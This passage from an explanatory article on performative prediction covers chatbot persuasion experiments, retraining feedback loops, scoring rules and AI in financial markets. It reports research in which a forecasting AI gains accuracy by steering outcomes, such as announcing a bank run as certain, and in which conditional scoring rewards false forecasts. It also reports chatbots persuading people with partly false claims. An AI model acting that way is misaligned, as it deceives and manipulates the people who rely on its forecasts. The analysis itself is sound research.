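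The evidence that pre-election polls affect voting is weaker. Westwood and colleagues describe field experiments in which callers told people about a poll showing a close race, and turnout rose among those who answered the phone. Postcards with similar messages had no detectable effect, perhaps because few people read them.

### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

A chatbot can change someone's vote by giving them reasons to prefer a candidate, even if it makes no forecast. Two large sets of experiments published in December 2025 tested how well this works.

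Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, asked people to chat with a language model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. About 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale of preference. The pro-Trump model had a smaller effect on likely Harris voters. In Canada and Poland, where about 1,500 and 2,100 people took part in 2025, the models moved opposing voters by around 10 points. The effects may have been smaller in the United States because Americans already had firm opinions about Trump.

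These effects are large compared with those of political advertising, but they faded. According to notes on *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, about a third of the effect remained more than a month later, which would be a little over one point for the American result.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) studied opinions on policy instead of candidates. In its experiments, 76,977 people in Britain talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Averaged across all versions, the chatbots moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The version that combined the most persuasive training and instructions moved it by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. One month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

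Both groups found that the models persuaded mainly by supplying many factual claims, some of them false. Personal tailoring added little. This matters for measurement because an untailored argument pushes everyone in the same direction, so the effects don't cancel out.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) extends the comparison to skilled human persuaders, and the models were still more persuasive. Hackenburg and others have also reported that AI can persuade people to take political actions, which are closer to voting than an answer on a scale is. None of the 2025 experiments measured a change in an election result.

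### What people ask in ordinary use

The people in these experiments agreed, usually for pay, to talk about politics with a model instructed to change their minds. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it isn't clear whether the effects would carry over to real campaigns (Nature Asia, 2025).

*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in October 2026. Only 8 percent said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article about the survey, reports that 76 percent of these users wanted to know candidates' positions, 71 percent wanted to check something they had heard elsewhere, and 40 percent asked for suggestions on how to decide their vote. That 40 percent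 is about 3 percent of all adults.

Chatbots' answers also differ. Lee describes a check by the nonprofit States United in which ChatGPT left out the list of candidates in 88.9 percent of questions about races for governor, and such answers do little to promote any candidate. But McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, reports that chatbots do sometimes recommend candidates and that they get voting facts wrong. A wrong polling date could keep someone from voting without changing their opinion.

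Rival campaigns can also respond. In 2018 Kalla and Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections and found that it had about zero average effect on people's choice of candidate. Messages that changed opinion when researchers measured it immediately tended to have no effect by election day. Chatbots may be more persuasive because they can respond to each objection. People might also trust an assistant they have used for months, and believe to be neutral, more than one they know is campaigning. The chatbot experiments could therefore underestimate the effect of ordinary use, though for most users they probably overestimate it by a lot.

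### From one conversation to a vote share

To turn an individual effect into a change in a candidate's vote share, multiply three numbers:

$$\Delta\,\text{share} = \text{exposure} \times \text{effect} \times \text{one-sidedness}$$

Exposure is the share of voters who consult a chatbot about the election. One-sidedness is the share of those voters who get answers favouring candidate A minus the share who get answers favouring candidate B. If those shares are 55 and 45 percent, one-sidedness is 0.1.

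*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey in which 21 percent of American adults had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. This estimate of exposure is more than twice Pew's, partly because it includes people who only planned to use AI. The invented scenarios below start from an effect of 4 points, close to Lin and colleagues' result for likely Trump voters.

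| Scenario | Exposure (percent) | Effect (points) | One-sidedness | Change in A's share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight lean | 21 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Slight lean, a month after the conversation | 21 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Slight lean, Pew's exposure | 8 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Every answer favours A | 21 | 4 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Every answer favours A, effect as in Canada and Poland | 21 | 10 | 1 | 2.1 |

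In a two-candidate race, the margin changes by twice as much as either candidate's vote share. A slight lean would therefore move the margin by 0.17 points, slightly less than Clinton's 0.2-point loss in Michigan. If every answer favoured one side, the margin would move by 1.7 points, enough to reverse several recent swing-state results.

The calculation probably overstates the chatbot's effect. It treats a 4-point move on a preference scale as 4 extra votes per 100 people, but someone who moves from 10 to 14 out of 100 still votes the same way. It also assumes that undecided people and loyal supporters of A respond as strongly as the opposing voters in the experiment. Of the three numbers, one-sidedness has the widest range and is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on the content of millions of private conversations. One-sidedness could be close to zero if chatbots tend to agree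 with whoever is asking, even when individual answers are far from neutral.

### Outages, bans and model updates

A chatbot outage just before an election would be a poor test of how chatbots affect voting, even though ChatGPT outages provided such a test for share trading. Many people vote early or decide weeks before, and losing a chatbot for three hours removes only a small part of the advice they received during the campaign. Votes also aren't recorded every five minutes, as share prices are. France counts turnout at several points during the day, so an outage there might reveal an effect on turnout, but not on whom people chose.

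A national ban lasts longer. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT began just before a regional election in Friuli-Venezia Giulia, but ChatGPT was only four months old and could hardly have influenced many voters. A ban today would affect far more people, but researchers would still have to compare one country with others that had different candidates and news, and many users would switch to another chatbot.

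Model updates offer a more promising test. As with stock picks, researchers can compare the answers of a chatbot's old and new versions. They can also survey its users, and users of other chatbots as a comparison group, before and after the update. The surveys would show whether opinion moves only on the topics where the answers changed. Researchers can repeat them after each update without waiting years for another election.

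Such a study would have to be very large. With an effect of 4 points and a one-sidedness of 0.1, opinion among users would shift by 0.4 points. Two separate polls would need about 245,000 users each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that shift. Interviewing the same people twice would require far fewer, because most of them won't have changed their minds. If only 5 percent switch sides between interviews, about 25,000 users would be enough, plus the comparison group.

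### One election day

Using actual election results is much harder. The obvious design compares the 50 American states, to see whether the candidate favoured by chatbots gained more where more people use them. Suppose the swing from the last election typically differs by 2 points between states for unrelated reasons, and chatbot use typically differs by 3 percentage points. The standard error of the estimated effect of going from no users to all users is then

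$$\frac{2}{0.03 \times \sqrt{50}} = 9.4 \text{ points}$$

while the true effect in the slight-lean scenario is 0.4. It would take more than 4,000 such elections for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Counties would provide more observations, but neighbouring counties swing together.

Forecasters face the same shortage of data. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, quoted in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), argue that presidential elections are too rare for their results to show how good a forecaster is. A forecast's influence on the vote is even harder to measure, because people see the forecast in the same week as debates, advertisements and scandals, and forecasters change it in response to those events. States with many chatbot users are also younger and more urban, and may react differently to the same news.

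Turnout is easier to study than vote choice because American states keep public records of who voted. Researchers could invite a random half of a large group of registered voters to use a chatbot for election questions, then look up whether each person voted. If turnout is near 50 percent, the study would need about 39,000 people in each half to detect a difference of 1 percentage point. If only half of those invited used the chatbot, the difference would halve and the study would need four times as many people. For vote choice, the researchers would have to ask people how they voted, or randomise the invitations by precinct and compare the official counts.

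## How feedback distorts accuracy and retraining

Developers usually judge a forecasting model by comparing its forecasts with what happened, and then retrain it on the same records. If people acted on the forecasts, both steps can go wrong.

Positive feedback hides part of a forecast's error. In the earlier house example, a feedback coefficient of $b = 0.5$ halved the visible error, so a popular estimate that is 10 percent off would look only 5 percent off. It would then seem more accurate than a rival estimate that is 6 percent off but that nobody reads. Negative feedback exaggerates errors. With $b = -0.5$, a popular traffic app that is 10 percent off looks 15 percent off, and so seems less accurate than a rival that is 12 percent off but that nobody uses.

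A *backtest*, which runs a new model on old data, misses both effects because nobody was acting on the model then. The house model would have an error of 10 percent in the backtest and 5 percent after launch, so its developers would think it had improved. The traffic model's error would rise from 10 to 15 percent, and its developers would probably blame a change in traffic. Comparing the two errors does help estimate $b$. In the simple model, the live error divided by the backtest error is $1 - b$ for any $b$ below 1, so a ratio of one half suggests that $b$ is 0.5. This estimate is rough, because the market may have changed or the model may have seen some of the test data in training.

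Historical data also contain the effects of past decisions. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin discuss a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low risk. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well, so the prediction was accurate on the historical records. Doctors who relied on it to decide whom to admit would have sent asthma patients home, and more of them would have died.

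### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction*, built this feedback into the mathematics of machine learning. Standard theory assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. They replaced it with $D(\theta)$, the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. The model's expected error after deployment is then

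$$PR(\theta) = E_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

where $z$ is a case, with its features and outcome, and $\ell$ is a measure of error such as the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The parameters appear twice because the model produces the forecasts and also influences the data used to score them.

A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest error of any model on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining it on those data gives the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower error after deployment, when each is measured on the data that its own deployment would produce.

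These can be different models, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. The same mathematics applies to a hypothetical video site that forecasts a visitor's chance of finishing a video and displays the video more prominently when the forecast is higher. If the forecast is $f$, the true chance is $0.7 + 0.2(f - 0.5)$.

| Forecast (percent) | True chance (percent) | Average squared error |
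|---|---|---|
| 70.0 | 74.0 | 0.1940 |
| 75.0 | 75.0 | 0.1875 |
| 83.3 | 76.7 | 0.1833 |

The stable forecast of 75 percent comes true. The optimal forecast is 83.3 percent, even though it is almost seven points too high, because it has a lower average squared error. That error is the unpredictability of the outcome plus the square of the forecast's bias. Raising the forecast from 75 to 83.3 percent makes more visitors finish, which cuts the unpredictability from 0.1875 to 0.1789 and adds only 0.0044 for the bias.

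The optimal forecast, 83.3 percent, gains from what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *steering*, which means changing the data instead of fitting them better. It would fail a backtest because its error would be 0.1944 on data collected while the site was forecasting 75 percent. But if the company ran a live trial and picked the model with the lowest error, it would pick this one, even if nobody there meant to influence visitors.

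Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close when feedback is weak and the measure of error is well behaved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that in general they can be far apart. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces give no reason to change it even if a better model exists.

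### Retraining on influenced data

In the house example, where $b = 0.5$, a published estimate of 440,000 dollars raised the sale price from 400,000 to 420,000. Suppose the website learns from each sale and values the next identical house at that price, while sellers and buyers keep expecting 400,000 before they see the estimate. The next house sells for 410,000, and the one after it for 405,000. The table shows what happens with other values of $b$ under the same assumptions.

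| Feedback coefficient | First estimate | First sale | Second sale | Third sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 440,000 | 420,000 | 410,000 | 405,000 |
| 1 | 440,000 | 440,000 | 440,000 | 440,000 |
| 1.2 | 440,000 | 448,000 | 457,600 | 469,120 |
| −0.5 | 440,000 | 380,000 | 410,000 | 395,000 |
| −1.2 | 440,000 | 352,000 | 457,600 | 330,880 |

Each retraining multiplies the error by $b$. If $b$ is between −1 and 1, the estimates settle at 400,000 dollars. If $b$ is above 1, they move further from 400,000 each time, and the website sees little sign of it. When $b = 1.2$, for example, a first estimate that is 40,000 dollars too high looks 8,000 too low, so the website raises the next one. If $b$ is below −1, the estimates alternate between too high and too low, and the error grows each time. Malik and Manzoor measured a coefficient of about 0.15 for Zestimates, at which less than 1 percent of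 an error would remain after three rounds.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this condition, using three quantities. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. (They measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, the average distance the data would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.) The curvature $\gamma$ describes how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the error can change when the data change by one unit. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

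$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this ratio is 0.5, seven rounds remove at least 99 percent of the distance. If it is 0.9, removing that much can take 44 rounds. For the squared error of a single number, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so the condition is the same as in the house example, where $b$ must lie between −1 and 1.

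If the curvature is zero, even very weak feedback can prevent convergence. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the model jumps between two extremes forever, because a small shift in the data is enough to make the other extreme the best choice. An app that sends every driver down whichever road was faster an hour ago has the same problem. Adding a penalty for extreme parameters makes retraining converge, though to a slightly different model.

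*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a stability guarantee that does not require weak feedback. The guarantee applies to online algorithms, which keep updating as data arrive, if they have low *regret*. An algorithm has low regret if, over time, it does almost as well as the best single model chosen in hindsight.

Developers can also dilute the feedback with other data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites earlier work showing that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise these retraining loops. In the house example with $b = 1.2$, suppose the website gives half the weight in retraining to identical houses that sold without an estimate. Its next estimate is 424,000 dollars instead of 448,000, and the one after that is 414,400. The error shrinks by 40 percent each round instead of growing by 20 percent.

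### When the records can't separate cause from forecast

To predict how a new model will change outcomes, a developer has to know how strongly the old model changed them. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, by Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, shows why ordinary records may not contain that information.

Suppose a website estimates every home's value at 2,000 dollars per square metre, and homes sell for exactly that. Buyers might value space at 2,000 dollars per square metre and ignore the website, or they might pay 1,000 dollars per square metre plus half the published estimate. Both explanations fit every sale perfectly, and more sales wouldn't show which is right, because two homes of the same size always get the same estimate. But if a new model raises the estimate to 2,200 dollars per square metre, prices will stay at 2,000 under the first explanation and rise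 to 2,100 under the second.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever the forecast is a fixed function of the inputs, unless the researcher can assume more about how forecasts and outcomes arise. They identify three conditions under which the records are enough.

Randomness in the forecasts is one way to measure their effect. If two identical homes sometimes get different price estimates by chance, the difference in their sale prices shows the effect of the estimates. The results apply to a new forecast only if the old system could have produced the same forecast for the same home.

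Another is a forecast that depends on the inputs in a more complicated way than the outcome does directly. Suppose buyers' own valuations rise in a straight line with floor area $x$, but the website's formula includes a term $5x^2$. If sale prices contain $2.5x^2$, that curve must come from the estimates, so $b$ is 0.5. This method requires no experiment, but the straight-line assumption is hard to trust. If buyers themselves value large homes more per square metre, the researcher will mistake their preferences for the website's influence.

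The last condition is that forecasts come in distinct categories, such as "high risk" and "low risk", which lets researchers use a regression discontinuity design. To estimate the effect far from the cutoff, they must assume that the forecast adds the same amount to the outcome whatever the other features are.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this on Census income data with simulated feedback. When the forecast was a fixed linear function of the inputs, giving a second model the recorded forecast as an extra input worsened its predictions about a new deployment. Under each of the three conditions, the extra input brought the error down to about that of a model trained on data from the new deployment. Even a little noise in the forecasts was enough to produce this improvement. Their method assumes no spillovers, so it doesn't apply directly to roads or share prices.

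### Keeping the influence measurable

Every condition depends on a record of the forecasts people saw. Companies should therefore log each forecast, its time, any random change they made to it and the model version. Reconstructing forecasts later with the current model doesn't work, as Zillow's revised graphs of past Zestimates show. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that public datasets for testing models rarely include such logs.

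A company that can randomise should do so a little. Say a website adds random errors of typically 2 percent to its estimates, and unexplained differences between homes typically move sale prices by 10 percent. With $N$ sales, the standard error of the estimated feedback coefficient is

$$\frac{10}{2\sqrt{N}}$$

or 0.05 for 10,000 sales. That is precise enough to detect a coefficient of 0.15. The random errors would typically change the price of a 400,000-dollar home by 1,200 dollars, so this isn't free for the people involved. In lending it could be much worse, because the bank would be assigning interest rates partly by chance, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say that regulation prevents this.

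Randomising the forecast doesn't show what would happen without one. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues' framework doesn't include that case, so it can't define the effect of deploying a model. Companies can measure this effect by withholding the forecast in some places or periods. For an individual medical prediction, withholding it from a group of patients may be enough, but a traffic app needs to do so for whole cities or days. These holdouts also supply retraining data that the forecast hasn't influenced. But if the forecast is useful, people in the holdout lose its benefit, and those in a holdout city may consult another company's app.

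Forecasters can also state their forecasts conditional on the response, as in the earlier Covid-19 example. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this for several pollution scenarios. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, a correct forecast is then guaranteed to exist if the stated response accounts for all of the forecast's influence. The Covid-19 forecasts would not meet this condition if frightening numbers also made people stay home by choice.

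Scoring conditional forecasts can also reward lying, because only the forecast for the scenario that happens can be checked. Suppose a hospital has a 30 percent chance of running out of beds without restrictions and no chance with them, and the government will impose restrictions if the forecast risk without them is above 50 percent. An honest forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.21. A forecaster who falsely says 60 percent gets the restrictions imposed, correctly predicts that the beds won't run out under them, and has an error of zero. One solution in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* is to reward the forecaster for how well things turn out for the decision-maker, plus a suitably scaled amount for accuracy.

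### What a forecast should aim at

Researchers disagree about whether a forecaster should predict what will happen once people react to the forecast, predict what would happen if they didn't react, or choose the forecast with the best consequences.

The argument for making a forecast account for people's reaction to it is that they can then take the number at face value. A driver, for example, wants to know how long the trip will take in the traffic that actually appears. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, likewise argue that a reader can't draw useful conclusions from a published probability if the true probability might be far from it.

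But a forecast can come true and still do harm. Zezulka and Genin imagine a forecaster trying to make accurate public predictions about the pneumonia patients. If the forecaster rates asthma patients as low risk, doctors send them home and many die. If the forecaster rates them as high risk, they get intensive care and do well. Both forecasts turn out wrong. To be right, the forecaster has to give them a middling risk, which leads to middling care and middling results.

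There may also be several correct forecasts. In an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. A published forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent would lead to a run with exactly that probability. If the newspaper kept replacing its forecast with the probability that resulted, a starting forecast just below 60 percent would drift to 10 percent, and one just above 60 would drift to 90.

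Zezulka and Genin want forecasters to predict counterfactual outcomes instead, ideally one for each available decision. "This patient is high risk" could mean that the patient will probably die unless doctors act, or will probably die whatever they do. Separate predictions with and without intensive care remove the ambiguity. People who disagree about goals can also use the same predictions. In their example of job training for the unemployed, some officials want to help those at highest risk of long-term unemployment, and others want to avoid wasting places. Swiss data suggest that high-risk workers gain most from training, so the two sides may be able to agree on whom to train.

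But these predictions rely on experiments or on assumptions about why people received different treatments. Zezulka and Genin also limit their argument to decisions about individuals, and assume that announcing the predictions doesn't change how well each treatment works. A price forecast that assumes nobody has seen it is less useful to an investor who trades after everyone has read it.

If forecasts change outcomes anyway, the forecaster could choose the forecast that does the most good. The best argument is that a public health forecast that prevents an epidemic is worth more than an accurate one that doesn't. Perdomo, whom Zezulka and Genin quote, suggests that predictions might "actively steer" outcomes "towards socially desirable targets".

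Zezulka and Genin object that this works by misleading people. In an invented case, officials in the Austrian city of Graz give training to workers at moderate risk. Modellers want more women to get training, so they label more women as moderate risk. The officials eventually notice that the scores have shifted, stop trusting them, and give the training to low-risk workers instead, who are more likely to be men. In the simple model, trying to use $b$ has changed $b$. The modellers have also chosen a social goal without asking anyone.

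Counterfactual predictions seem best for deciding whom to treat or train, while predictions that account for people's reactions to them are best for someone who is only affected by the outcome, such as a driver. Steering people is easier to defend when it is done through an open recommendation than through a distorted forecast. For example, an app can recommend a slightly slower route to relieve congestion and still display the accurate travel time.

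### When accuracy pays for steering

A forecaster with no social goal may still steer outcomes to get a better score. The bank-run example shows how. The table gives the results of Oesterheld and colleagues' formula for several announcements.

| Announced chance of a run (percent) | True chance (percent) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.2 | 0.078 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 0.090 |
| 60 | 60.0 | 0.240 |
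| 90 | 90.0 | 0.090 |
| 100 | 94.6 | 0.054 |

An AI gets the best score by announcing that a run is certain, which makes one almost certain to happen. Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that an honest forecast gets the best expected score when the forecast can't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when the forecast does affect the outcome, every strictly proper rule fails to reward honesty in some cases, even if there is only one correct forecast and the feedback is weak. In their simulations with squared error, the announced forecasts were often off by more than 5 to 10 percent.

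They also show that, for a yes-or-no question, a scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to an honest one if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. This is impossible with three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, finds the same incentive to manipulate yes-or-no outcomes and constructs a simple class of rules that removes it.

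How developers train the model also matters. Oesterheld and colleagues find that repeatedly retraining a model on data influenced by its previous version leads to honest or nearly honest forecasts. The danger is greater when developers try many models on the public and keep the one that scores best in use.

### Two models of AI in financial markets

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, apply performative prediction to markets in which many institutions use similar AI. In their model, a fall in prices feeds back into AI forecasts, which lead to more selling and a further fall. If each round is $r$ times as large as the one before, the total is

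$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

times the original fall. The ratio $r$ rises with the share of institutions using AI, the similarity of their signals and the strength of the feedback. Meng and Chen put it between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make losses in extreme events 18 to 54 percent larger.

These percentages come from the model, not from observed market crashes. The estimate of feedback strength is based on how long gaps between share prices and companies' underlying value tend to last. Meng and Chen acknowledge that such gaps could also last because investors learn gradually.

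Their companion paper, *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, models how trading signals lose their value. The half-life of a signal, the time it takes to lose half its excess return, is

$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{\theta + \delta}$$

where $\theta$ is the signal's natural monthly rate of decay and $\delta$ is the extra decay caused by AI trading. With $\theta = 0.012$ and no AI, the half-life is 58 months. The model puts it at 18 months today, which implies that $\delta$ is about 0.027. A model retrained on current prices would then find the signal less than a third as strong as it would be without AI trading. It could not tell from those prices alone that the trading was the cause.

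| Result | Change or range | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of institutions' portfolios (0 to 1) | 0.089 to 0.100 | Measured from filings |
| Overlap in ten largest holdings | 37.7 to 51.9 percent | Measured from filings |
| Increase in extreme losses | 18 to 54 percent | Calculated from the model |
| Largest market fall, from low to high AI use and similarity | 13.8 to 39.8 percent | Simulated |
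| Half-life of a trading signal | 58 to 18 months | Calculated from the model |
| Similarity of portfolios, companion paper | 0.21 to 0.30 | Simulated |
| Median quantitative fund's yearly abnormal return | 3.6 to 1.0 percent | Simulated |

Portfolio similarity measured from the filings rose about 12 percent, while the simulation in the companion paper produced a 42 percent rise. The periods differ slightly, but the simulation shouldn't count as confirmation of the measured rise. Even the measured rise may have little to do with AI. Index funds grew over those years, and a few technology companies came to dominate the market, so many portfolios would have become more alike anyway. Meng and Chen try to separate AI's contribution with an instrumental variable and describe their causal evidence as suggestive.

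*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* calibrates its simulation to match a half-life that shortens from about 60 months to 18, so the simulated fall in fund returns does not test the half-life either. The paper also describes the difference-in-differences test around releases of language models, but it lists the expected signs of the effects instead of estimates.

The same trade can partly fulfil an AI forecast and destroy the forecast's value, so the two papers need not conflict, even though one describes the first effect and the other the second. If a model predicts that a 100-dollar share will rise to 105 and its users immediately bid it up to 104, the forecast has largely come true, but anyone who buys now can expect to gain only 1 dollar.
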